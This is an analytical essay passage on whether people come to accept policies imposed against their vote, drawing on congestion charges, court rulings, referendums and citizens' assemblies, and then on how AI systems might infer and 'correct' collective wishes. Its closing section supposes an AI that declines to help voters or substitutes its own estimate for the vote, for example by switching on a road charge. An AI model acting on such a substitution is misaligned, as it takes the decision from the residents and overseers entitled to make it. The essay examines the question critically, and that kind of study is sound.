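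*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) distinguishes people's own attitudes from perceived norms, or what they believe other people think. In the first study, an experiment, more than 1,600 people read an article about the coming case, in versions that differed on how the Court was likely to rule (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). People who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

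The second study, which surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, gave a different result. The real ruling changed what people thought other Americans believed but not, on average, their own opinions, as Tankard and Paluck's research group explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

The experiment is good evidence that news of a ruling can change opinion, since the readers of the different articles were otherwise alike, but it provides little evidence about whether the change lasts. The survey followed a real ruling, but it had no comparison group because everyone in the country heard about the ruling. The survey also ended four weeks later, too soon to detect a slow change in opinion.

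Perceived norms may also affect what people tell interviewers. A man who believes that his neighbours have come to accept same-sex marriage may keep his objections to himself. Iowa's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage in April 2009, and Caroline Tolbert and her colleagues interviewed 503 voters just before and just after the ruling. According to Pacific Standard's *If It's Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*, younger and less religious voters were among the most likely to become more supportive, and the researchers thought that new norms had pressured some people to change the attitudes they expressed. Iowans voted three of the judges out of office in 2010.

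Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019), in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, analysed about a million responses from a longer period, 12 years. They partly avoided the problem of guarded answers by including a test of implicit bias, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Because states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, the team could compare the trend in each state before and after legalisation there.

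Bias was already falling before legalisation and fell faster afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the law's effect. If bias in a state had been falling by one point a year and then fell by ten points in the five years after legalisation, the comparison would attribute all ten points to the law, even though five would have come anyway.

Bias rose in states that allowed same-sex marriage only because the federal ruling required it. The psychologist Eric Hehman, who worked on the study, told McGill University (2019) that support in those states may not yet have reached a tipping point. But the states also differed from the others in many ways, including religion and politics, so outside imposition may not have caused the rise. Hehman also accepts that laws and opinion may influence each other, since legislators are more likely to act when opinion is already moving.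 The respondents were volunteers who had found the test online, and the people who take such a test in a given year may differ from those who took it five years before.

*Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* mentions that researchers found a similar acceleration in Europe. The review *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* lists four responses that scholars have proposed: backlash, greater acceptance, polarisation and no effect. It concludes that research generally links legal marriage with greater support for gay people's rights. A government considering an override can't assume that its case will follow the average, especially if it is acting from outside.

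### Prohibition and school busing

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks in January 1920 by amending its constitution. Two thirds of each house of Congress had approved the amendment, as had nearly every state legislature. There was no national vote on it, and reliable opinion polls did not yet exist, so it is unclear whether Prohibition defied a majority. It is better evidence on whether people come to like a law they live under.

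Many Americans evidently kept drinking under Prohibition. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated, largely from alcohol-related deaths and arrests, that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level and then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent. In the 1933 elections for state conventions on repeal, about 73 per cent of voters chose delegates who favoured it. The Depression had helped to change their minds, because a legal drinks trade would create jobs and tax revenue.

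Repeal required a second constitutional amendment. Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write Prohibition, had joked that a hummingbird had as much chance of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail as repeal did of passing. Measures that are this hard to reverse can last without public support. If repeal had failed in one chamber of Congress, the ban might have lasted for decades, and its survival would have looked like acceptance.

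School busing lasted longer without becoming popular. In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed judges to order that children be bused to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. In a 1972 national survey, about one in seven white Americans favoured busing Black and white children from one school district to another. In 1996, still only about one in three did. But white Americans had almost completely accepted the aim of integrated schools by the early 1980s, when about nine in ten thought that Black and white children should go to the same schools, up from about a third in 1942.

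Many white families in Boston and other cities responded to busing by moving to the suburbs or paying for private schools. Their departure, like that of the East Germans who fled west, complicates any later measure of opinion, because a school district that loses its angriest parents will look more favourable to busing.

Busing's unpopularity doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because they were enforcing Black children's constitutional rights, which did not depend on white parents' approval. A measure can also succeed without ever winning the public approval its supporters hoped for. The economist Rucker Johnson found that Black children who spent more years in desegregated schools stayed in education longer and earned more as adults, without measurable harm to white children.

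### Stockholm's trial and referendum

Stockholm comes closest to the hypothetical town. Before the 2002 election, its Social Democratic mayor promised no road tolls in the next term. Afterwards, the national party needed the Greens' support to govern, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge in return. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, describes the furious debate that followed, in which the most common complaint was that the charge lacked democratic legitimacy. Opponents were confident they would win a referendum and proposed one, but the authorities scheduled it for after the trial.

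Stockholm's trial of congestion charges ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent. Eliasson compiles surveys that asked, "How would you vote in a referendum about the Stockholm congestion charges?"

| Survey | Situation | Would vote yes, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
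| 2005 | Shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge back in force | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in force | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in force | 68% |

In the referendum of September 2006, 53 per cent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. On the same day, the Social Democrats lost power in Stockholm and nationally to parties that had opposed the charge but had promised to respect the referendum result. Those parties brought the charge back in 2007. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, report that support in the city had passed 70 per cent by 2013.

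Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force. The result depended on who counted as a member of the public, because the charge would have lost if all the votes had been counted together. But Eliasson points out that the only neighbouring municipalities to hold votes were those with conservative or liberal majorities where polls showed opposition to the charge, so the combined total isn't a fair measure of the region either.

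### Why opinion moved in Stockholm

Support seems to have risen only partly because residents saw the queues shrink and learned that the charge worked. Belief in its benefits rose in 2006, but by 2010 and 2011 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion. Among car owners who paid it often, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

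Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, studied answers to a hypothetical referendum in four cities and concluded that people mainly tend to support whatever is already in place. As in the endowment effect, drivers may value the time they save more once they have it. If that is the main reason for the 68 per cent approval in Stockholm, the city looks like a town in which each policy creates its own support, and the approval is weaker evidence of the charge's merits than it seems.

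Eliasson thinks people also came to understand the issue differently. During the campaign they argued about whether motorists were selfish and whether the government had cheated them. After the referendum, politicians of every party accepted the charge, and a deal with the national government reserved the revenue for a new motorway, so supporting the charge no longer meant disapproving of cars. Parties probably also influenced their supporters' views. The referendum may have removed one of the strongest objections, that nobody had asked the public. All this happened within about two years, and the surveys can't show how much each change contributed.

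Many residents didn't notice that they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share intending to vote yes rose by 19 points, counting people who answered "don't know", but in 2007 only 13 per cent of respondents said they had become more positive during 2006. Some residents who are asked whether they mind having been overridden will therefore no longer remember that they were.

Residents also underestimated how much they had cut their own driving. Their answers implied that they had reduced their trips into the centre by 5 to 10 per cent, but private car trips had fallen by about 30 per cent. A standard traffic model did much better, predicting a 16 per cent fall in all traffic during charging hours when the actual fall was 20 per cent. But models of this kind, which assume that people weigh their time against their money, don't explain why attitudes changed, so an official who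 can forecast behaviour very well may still have little idea what people will come to approve of.

Eliasson finds it troubling to advise politicians to impose a policy because voters will like it afterwards. He quotes a colleague, Karin Brundell-Freij, who asks how planners can avoid treating the fact that preferences can change as a mandate to shape them as planners like. He says he can't answer that from his findings.

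### Gothenburg, Edinburgh and New York

Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a similar charge in January 2013, mainly to help pay for a rail tunnel and other projects. Shortly beforehand, 27 per cent of residents supported it. Support rose once the charge was in force, but in September 2014 a majority still voted to abolish it. Börjesson and Kristoffersson put that majority at 55 per cent, while Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* puts it at 57 per cent. Referendums in Sweden are not binding. The parties concluded that they could cut congestion by other means but couldn't finance the tunnel without the charge, so in March 2015 the council voted to keep it.

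That plainly overrode a recorded vote, and the people who did it needed the money. Börjesson and Kristoffersson found that support was falling again by March 2016, after the council had raised the charge and the tunnel had become unpopular. They think the city failed to involve residents in the decision.

Edinburgh held a referendum on congestion charging before introducing it. *Implementing Congestion Charging*, by Gaunt, Rye and Ison, describes a plan to charge drivers up to £2 a day for crossing either of two rings around the city. Councillors exempted Edinburgh residents who lived outside the outer ring from paying to cross it, against their officers' advice, and three neighbouring councils went to court over the exemption. In the postal referendum of February 2005, 74 per cent voted against the charge (133,678 to 45,965) on a turnout of 62 per cent, and the city dropped the plan.

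Campaigners often use the contrast with Stockholm to argue that cities should introduce charges before holding a vote. In Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, the group's director says that a trial lets people see the benefits and changes their perceptions. But the two cities differed in more than timing. The survey in *Public Acceptability of Road User Charging* (Gaunt, Rye and Allen, 2007) found that Edinburgh's voters had understood the scheme poorly and doubted that it would cut congestion or improve public transport. Car owners strongly opposed it, and people without cars supported it only weakly. The questionnaire went to 1,300 households and 368 people replied, so the survey may have missed those who cared least.

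There is also reason to doubt that a trial would have rescued the Edinburgh scheme. Support in Stockholm rose by 19 points, from 34 per cent just before the trial to 53 per cent in the referendum. In Gothenburg it rose by 16 to 18 points between the last poll and the vote. If Edinburgh's 26 per cent had risen by 19 points, the charge would still have lost, with 45 per cent. Polls and votes aren't strictly comparable, but initial support probably mattered as much as the trial.

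New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan on 5 January 2025. Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) compares two statewide polls of voters, in which support rose from 29 per cent in December 2024 to 33 per cent in March 2025 and opposition fell from 51 to 40 per cent. But the December poll asked whether people supported the governor's decision to bring in the toll (Streetsblog NYC, *Wednesday's Headlines*, 2025), while the March poll asked whether the toll should stay. The March poll sampled 806 voters (amNewYork, 2025), and with samples of about that size, a four-point rise in support could easily be chance.

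People who lived with the toll supported it more than people who mainly drove in from outside. Siena Research Institute's *Hochul* (2025) reports that city voters wanted to keep it by 42 to 35 per cent, while suburban voters wanted to end it by 48 to 30. But many city residents don't own cars, so experience of the toll isn't the only possible reason for the difference.

The wording of a question can change the result as much as months of experience can. In one statewide poll, the Partnership for New York City found that 27 per cent supported the toll, but 59 per cent said President Trump should let it continue. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that city voters opposed the toll by 54 to 41 per cent but disapproved of his attempt to end it by 49 to 45. Some voters may have accepted the toll because it was already there, and others may only have disliked the president's interference. In Boston,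 which has no charge, pollsters asked in June 2026, "would you be willing to pay to drive downtown if there was less traffic". Sixty-nine per cent said no, but a commuter who takes the train could say no and still vote for a charge on drivers.

### Holding the same vote twice

Governments that lose a referendum sometimes hold another without first trying out the policy. In June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. Denmark then negotiated exemptions from the single currency and several other policies, so the second vote, in May 1993, was on a changed proposal. This time 56.7 per cent voted yes.

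Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty, which prepared the EU to admit new members, in June 2001 and accepted it in October 2002. About 530,000 people voted no each time, but the yes votes doubled, from about 450,000 to 906,000, because turnout rose from 35 to almost 50 per cent. Perhaps hardly anyone who voted in both referendums changed their mind. The government had obtained a declaration about Irish neutrality before the second vote, but much of the difference came from people who had not voted in the first.

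A second vote is fairer to the public than an override, since voters can refuse again. But governments gain an unfair advantage by choosing when to hold one. Suppose opinion wavers, so that a proposal has a 40 per cent chance of winning on any given day. If a government holds up to three votes and stops at the first yes, the proposal has a 78 per cent chance of passing. Fixing the dates in advance, or letting opponents demand a repeat after a yes, would remove most of this advantage.

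### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A government can also try to improve the conditions in which people form opinions before it asks them to decide. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly works similarly, usually over several weekends, and ends with recommendations.

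For *America in One Room*, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, health care and other issues. The researchers also surveyed 844 people who hadn't attended. Among Republicans who took part, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from about 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from about 83 to 59 per cent. These were among the largest changes.

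About a year later, attendees still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute this mainly to greater political engagement. People can stay engaged after their opinions on the minimum wage have reverted, so the later results don't show that all the original changes lasted.

The comparison group makes it unlikely that the news that weekend caused the changes, but it can't show which part of the event did. Participants may have learned facts, warmed to strangers from the other party, or sensed which answers the organisers would welcome. People who accept an invitation to spend four days discussing politics also probably differ from those who decline, even when the participants match the country in age, income and party.

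Ireland has gone further than most countries in linking citizens' assemblies to referendums. Its Convention on the Constitution had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and 79 per cent of its members recommended allowing same-sex marriage. In May 2015, 62 per cent of voters agreed. A later assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 64 per cent of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the ban.

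The assemblies may not have changed many voters' minds. In an exit poll after the abortion referendum, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly may have mattered more to politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now see that ordinary people would discuss it calmly and support a change.

Irish voters have also turned down proposals that began in these bodies. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73 per cent rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the Convention had narrowly supported. In March 2024 they rejected new constitutional wording on the family and on care, with 68 and 74 per cent voting no. Both proposals were based on recommendations from an assembly on gender equality, though the government had weakened the one on care.

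Most voters haven't taken part in the deliberation. Suppose the hypothetical town chooses ten residents to study the road charge, and they start out 6 to 4 against it, the same split as in the town. After three weekends they favour it by 7 to 3. If nobody else changes their mind, the town still opposes the charge by 57 to 43.

The council might then bring in the charge on the grounds that the ten have shown what the other 90 would think if they had time. That would again be correction, based on the assembly rather than the forecast. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens who defer blindly to such a group lose control over the laws they live under, however representative the group is. If the assembly publishes its reasons and the town votes again, residents can learn from the assembly and still reject the charge.

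In France, a convention of 184 citizens considered assisted dying, and in 2023 about three quarters of them favoured allowing some form of it. The National Assembly first passed a bill in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199. Polls had shown strong public support for years, so the convention mostly gave legislators detail and political cover. Members of parliament still made the decision, and they could follow the convention's advice without overriding majority opinion.

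### The reforms that nobody polls

Well-known cases of opinion turning in favour of a reform are a biased sample, because reforms that stay unpopular are less likely to survive. Suppose governments impose 100 unpopular measures, 60 become popular, and later governments repeal 30 of the other 40. A researcher who studies the 70 measures still in force will find that people came to support six out of seven, although the true rate was six out of ten.

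Politicians are also more likely to impose a measure if they expect opinion to turn in its favor, so the proposals they abandon might have done worse than the ones they tried. A mayor who cites Stockholm as proof that residents will come to support her policy should at least consider Gothenburg, Prohibition, and the schemes that councils dropped after a few bad polls.

### Where the final decision lay

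| Method | Example | How the public could stop the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Act of parliament | Death penalty in Britain and France | By electing different politicians, although France put abolition in its constitution in 2007 |
| Court ruling | Same-sex marriage and busing in the United States | By amending the constitution or waiting for different judges |
| Constitutional amendment | Prohibition | By a second amendment, which took nearly 14 years |
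| Trial, then a vote the parties had promised to obey | Stockholm | By voting no |
| Permanent charge, then an advisory vote | Gothenburg | By persuading or replacing the council |
| Vote without a trial | Edinburgh | By voting no |
| Assembly, then a binding referendum | Ireland | By voting no |

Stockholm, Edinburgh and Ireland left the decision to voters, who rejected something in two of the three. Voters' approval is more informative when they are able and willing to reject. The Irish vote to remove the abortion ban, for example, cannot be explained as voters merely getting used to a law they had no means of changing.

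Even so, Stockholm's residents did not control the timing. Going by the polls, the charge would have lost heavily in a 2005 referendum, and it won a year later because politicians had held the trial before the vote. The city could have held a referendum on whether to run the trial, but the proposal would probably have lost too.

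## How AI systems infer and correct collective wishes

Stockholm's politicians ran their trial without knowing whether residents would come to like the charge. An AI system could try to work that out beforehand from data about the people concerned. In the hypothetical town, it would go through five steps:

1. It collects choices, such as ballots, survey answers and records of who drives where.
2. It models the errors in those choices, by assuming some relation between what people choose and what they value.
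3. It estimates what each resident would choose without the errors.
4. It aggregates the estimates into one result for the town.
5. It advises the council, or acts on the result itself.

A system that only adds up ballots skips the second and third steps. A system that completes all five may report that 58 residents want the charge. A council that sees only this figure can't tell how much of it came from the ballots and how much from the assumptions about error.

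### A model of unreliable choosers

Researchers who infer people's values from their behaviour, a field called inverse reinforcement learning, usually assume that people tend to choose what they value but sometimes slip. The standard formula, known as the Boltzmann or noisy-choice model, gives the probability that a person chooses option *a*:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

Here R is how much she values an option, β is how reliably she chooses what she values, and the sum runs over all the options *b*. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks the option she values most. Suppose a resident values free driving at 1 and the road charge at 0. The probability that she votes for free driving is 73 per cent if β is 1 and 88 per cent if β is 2.

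*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several advantages of the model, such as that it applies to direct comparisons between options as well as to actions, but objects that noise can't account for all the ways people fail to act optimally. Some errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of error damaged estimates of people's preferences far more than the errors themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A system that assumes all errors are random infers that she considers the nearby reward almost as good as the distant one.

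Other results are more encouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person lead to only small errors in the inferred values. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β from data handles many known biases, and that overestimating β is particularly harmful. This harm is expected, since a system that assumes people never make mistakes will treat a mistake as a considered wish. But estimating β requires many choices by the same person, and each resident voted only once.

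*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong value for the reliability parameter β doesn't change the inferred order of preferences, as long as β is positive. This is reassuring when inferring one person's preferences, but less so when a system adds up strength of feeling across a town. If a woman would vote for free driving 73 per cent of the time, the model puts the difference in value she places on the two options at 1 if β is 1, and at 2 if β is one half. Assuming she is half as reliable would therefore double her weight in the total.

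### Why choices cannot separate error from preference

The sign of β matters much more than its size. Because (−β) × (−R) = βR, the model predicts exactly the same choices when the signs of both β and R are reversed. For example, a resident who values free driving at 1 and has a β of 1 votes for it 73 per cent of the time, and so does a resident who values it at −1 and has a β of −1. An observer therefore cannot tell, from any number of ballots, whether a resident likes free driving and usually votes for what she likes, or would prefer the charge and usually votes against her own wishes.

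Suppose a town's 100 residents vote 60 to 40 against a charge, and each has a one in six chance of voting against their real wishes. The result then implies that about 65 residents really oppose the charge, since five sixths of 65 plus one sixth of 35 is 60. If the chance of a mistaken vote is instead five in six, the same result implies that only 35 oppose it. So if mistakes are random and less common than correct votes, the real majority is larger than the recorded one. To reverse the result, an AI system has to assume either that most people vote against their own wishes or that the mistakes are concentrated among those who voted against the charge.

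Researchers normally require β to be positive, which rules out the town of people who vote against themselves. This assumption is sensible, but nobody derived it from people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They replace the formula with any "planner", meaning any rule that turns a person's values into behaviour, and show that every set of values fits every pattern of behaviour given a suitable planner. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

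Three absurd explanations would fit the 60 votes in the town perfectly. The opponents might value nothing and vote no regardless. They might value whatever they do and never make a mistake. Or they might hate everything they do and always do the worst thing available.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help. Reversing a sensible explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version is about as simple, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. They argue, though they don't prove, that any sensible account of human error must be much more complicated. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will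 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. When a woman says she ticked the wrong box, her neighbours usually believe her. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so a system can't simply ask everyone which of their choices were mistakes.

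*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from AI practice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Laundering her preferences requires someone to decide what counts as bias and how much information is enough. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values together with the reasons behind them, but admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. For now, a council that buys software to find residents' true wishes also accepts someone else's judgment about which preferences are defective.

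### One opponent in six

Living with a charge can also change people's minds, even if they made no mistake when they voted. Suppose the system assumes that some of the 60 opponents would come to support the charge and that none of the 40 supporters would turn against it. If ten opponents changed sides, the town would be split 50 to 50. So if the system assumes that more than one in six opponents would change their minds, it reports a majority for the charge.

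The closer the vote, the weaker the assumption needed to reverse it. If *s* is the share of voters opposed, the result flips once more than (*s* − ½)/*s* of them are assumed to convert.

| Recorded vote, opponents first | Share of opponents who would have to change sides |
|---|---|
| 51–49 | More than 2% |
| 55–45 | More than 9% |
| 60–40 | More than 17% |
| 80–20 | More than 38% |

Supporters may change their minds too. If one in ten of the 40 turned against the charge, more than 14 of the 60, or 23 per cent, would have to switch to supporting it for there to be a majority in favour.

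A system could base its assumption on other cities. In Stockholm, the rise in support up to the referendum equalled 29 per cent of the original opponents, and in Gothenburg 22 to 25 per cent. Any of these rates would flip the town's vote. But two cities are a small sample, and places that dropped their plans for a charge might have seen smaller gains. A system that assumed 20 per cent would report 52 supporters and one that assumed 15 per cent would report 49, and the ballots are equally consistent with both assumptions.

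### Extrapolated volition

The idea that an AI should act on what people would want under better conditions goes back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He thought people's extrapolated wishes could then replace this starting point, and wrote that he might scrap the idea within a year.

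Fred's case is easy because everyone accepts that he wants the diamond. The 12 residents with the wrong traffic forecast are somewhat like him. The man who objects to the charge on principle is not, because correcting a factual error wouldn't change his mind. A system would have to decide which of his wishes about himself to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky's method of aggregation also differs from a vote because it weighs how strong and clear each preference is. A weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. Ballots don't record strength, so the majority could lose because of the system's estimate, which depends partly on the reliability it assigns to each person.

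He included several safeguards. The system would need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would stop and call a programmer. It would also leave options open where the future depended on decisions people hadn't yet made. This seems to apply to a town where either road policy would win majority support once in force, so a cautious version of the system might leave the choice to the voters.

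Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky didn't apply this rule to an immensely powerful AI, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted a deadly wish would not help him. That is a fair reason to make an exception for deadly wishes, but free parking and free driving are rarely deadly in that sense.

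### Tools that estimate a collective will

Existing tools are more limited. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews several, including the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the group might accept. A second model, trained on how each participant ranked statements about another subject, predicts how each would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines these predictions to select four drafts. The participants then rank the four themselves, criticise the winner and repeat the process. The predictions determine which statements participants see, but the participants make the final choice. The groups averaged about five members, far fewer than a decision for a whole city would involve.

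The aggregation step can change the result even if a system knows everyone's preferences perfectly. An example from Revel and Pénigaud can be adapted to the town. Seven residents rank free driving, a road charge and a parking levy:

- Four put free driving first, the charge second and the levy third.
- Two put the charge first, the levy second and free driving third.
- One puts the levy first, the charge second and free driving third.

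More residents rank free driving first than any other option. But if each first place is worth two points and each second place one, the charge wins by nine points to eight. Both methods are defensible, and the residents' rankings don't determine which to use.

Some tools instead look for statements that "bridge" opposing groups. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans approve of another. The second is more bridging because it has more support in its less favourable group, 30 per cent compared with 10. But if the two groups are the same size, the first has 45 per cent support overall and the second only 32.5. Bridging may be a good way to find a topic for a meeting, but a council would be wrong to call the second statement the will of the people.

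Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it, and that these tools should help people understand themselves and one another without making binding decisions. One of their reasons is that it is hard to check whether a language model has treated everyone's contribution equally, whereas anyone can follow a count of hands. Their argument holds even if the estimates are good, because a faithful summary of what residents think would still be one of several possible summaries.

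### How well models predict votes

Predicting how someone will vote is easier to test than correcting the vote, because researchers can compare the prediction with the choice. Gudiño-Rosero first published such a test with two colleagues in 2024 and includes it in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between policies, two at a time, from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained language models on data from half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

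The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own candidate's policies. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

All six main models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a degree. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers from each group for these comparisons, so the shortage of conservatives among the volunteers doesn't explain the difference.

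Uneven errors can matter more than the overall error rate. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents oppose a charge and 40 support it, and a model correctly predicts how about 78 of them will vote. If it is correct for 78 per cent of each group, it predicts about 56 votes against the charge and gets the winner right. If it is correct for 70 per cent of opponents and 90 per cent of supporters, it predicts 46 votes against (42 opponents and 4 misclassified supporters) and gets the winner wrong.

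When errors are less lopsided, many of them cancel out, and a model can estimate a group's preferences more accurately than any one member's. Gudiño-Rosero compared how often a small sample of volunteers chose each policy with how often all 267 did. The choices of a random 5 per cent accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation between policies. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. With a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. So the method helps most when very few people have been asked, which is also when asking more people would help most. The volunteers weren't a representative sample of Brazil, so even a good estimate of their preferences can't be taken as an estimate of the country's.

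This accuracy is no evidence that a model can correct people's wishes. A model that correctly predicts nine votes in ten could still be wrong about what people would want with better information or after living with quiet streets for a year. In most cases, nobody can observe those wishes to check the model against them.

### Stand-ins for people who don't vote

Some researchers have considered using AI to represent citizens who abstain. Suppose another 40 residents of the town were entitled to vote on the charge but did not. If the system predicts that 31 would support it and nine would oppose it, adding these predicted votes turns a result of 60–40 against into 71–69 in favour. The system hasn't contradicted anything the abstainers said, but it has reversed the decision of those who voted. Some of the abstainers may have been content to leave the matter to their neighbours. In many countries,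 people with less education are less likely to vote, and the Brazilian models predicted their choices less accurately.

Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that some voting methods are more resilient than majority voting to the biases and inconsistencies of AI stand-ins for voters. The Swiss city of Aarau used a method of this kind in 2023 to let residents divide 50,000 francs among local projects. Each of the 1,703 voters spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects, and a rule called equal shares gave every voter the same share of the budget to influence. The greater resilience is plausible, because misjudging a few people's points might replace one small project with another, whereas two wrong votes can reverse a majority result of 71 to 69. A town deciding whether to have a road charge can't spread the risk in this way.

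### Aspirations in place of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should serve what people aspire to instead of trying to match aggregate preferences. In their view, human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, even when those preferences are coherent and widely shared. For example, users say they want accurate and honest answers, but they tend to rate answers higher when a model agrees with them or flatters them. Kazeev and Phan want AI to pursue competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and respect for the law, regardless of what users reward. Within those limits, different people and communities could make different trade-offs between legitimate values.

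This threatens the town's majority less than it might seem to. Paying for quieter streets looks like a legitimate trade-off, so the system would leave the decision to the residents and give the 12 misinformed opponents the right forecast. A ballot is also closer to a stated aspiration than a traffic record is, so a system that follows aspirations should give a resident's vote more weight than how often he drives.

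However, favoring what people say over what they do is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It seems right when people say they want accurate information, because hardly anyone would defend being misled. It is less clearly right for someone who says she ought to drive less but enjoys every journey. The further "aspirations" extend beyond a few standards like accuracy, the more Berlin's warning about real selves applies to the proposal.

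Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system that aims at good outcomes will discover that a comforting lie sometimes works better than the truth, for instance in getting a patient to take her medicine. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do, so a lie's benefits can't justify it. Under this rule, the system couldn't exaggerate the town's pollution figures to win over 11 opponents, however likely they were to be grateful.

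### Four ways to depart from what people said

Systems that reach the same estimate can use it very differently. The table ranks four such systems by how much of the decision they leave to the residents, from most to least.

| Departure | What the system does in the town | What residents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a doubt | Reports the 60–40 vote and adds that support may rise with experience | Everything they could do before |
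| Reframing the question | Suggests asking about a one-year trial instead of a permanent charge | Answer either question, or insist on the original one |
| Declining to help | Refuses to write a leaflet claiming that the charge will lengthen journeys | Write it themselves or find someone else to do it |
| Substituting another result | Switches the charge on | Complain, and try to have it switched off |

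The order can change with the circumstances. Declining to write a leaflet is a small matter, but if only the system can operate the town's traffic signals, refusing to carry out a decision about them amounts to a veto. Reframing is mild when the system openly proposes a new question. If it quietly picks the wording that gets the most support, it starts to change the opinions it is supposed to measure, and residents may never learn that another wording would have given a different result.

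Flagging a doubt requires the least confidence in the estimate, because residents can ignore the warning if it is wrong. Substitution requires the most, and even an accurate estimate would not by itself give the system a right to act on it. Refusal falls in between. Kazeev and Phan treat it as the fallback when a system can't do what people ask without lying or breaking the law, which is a much narrower ground than disagreeing with how they voted.

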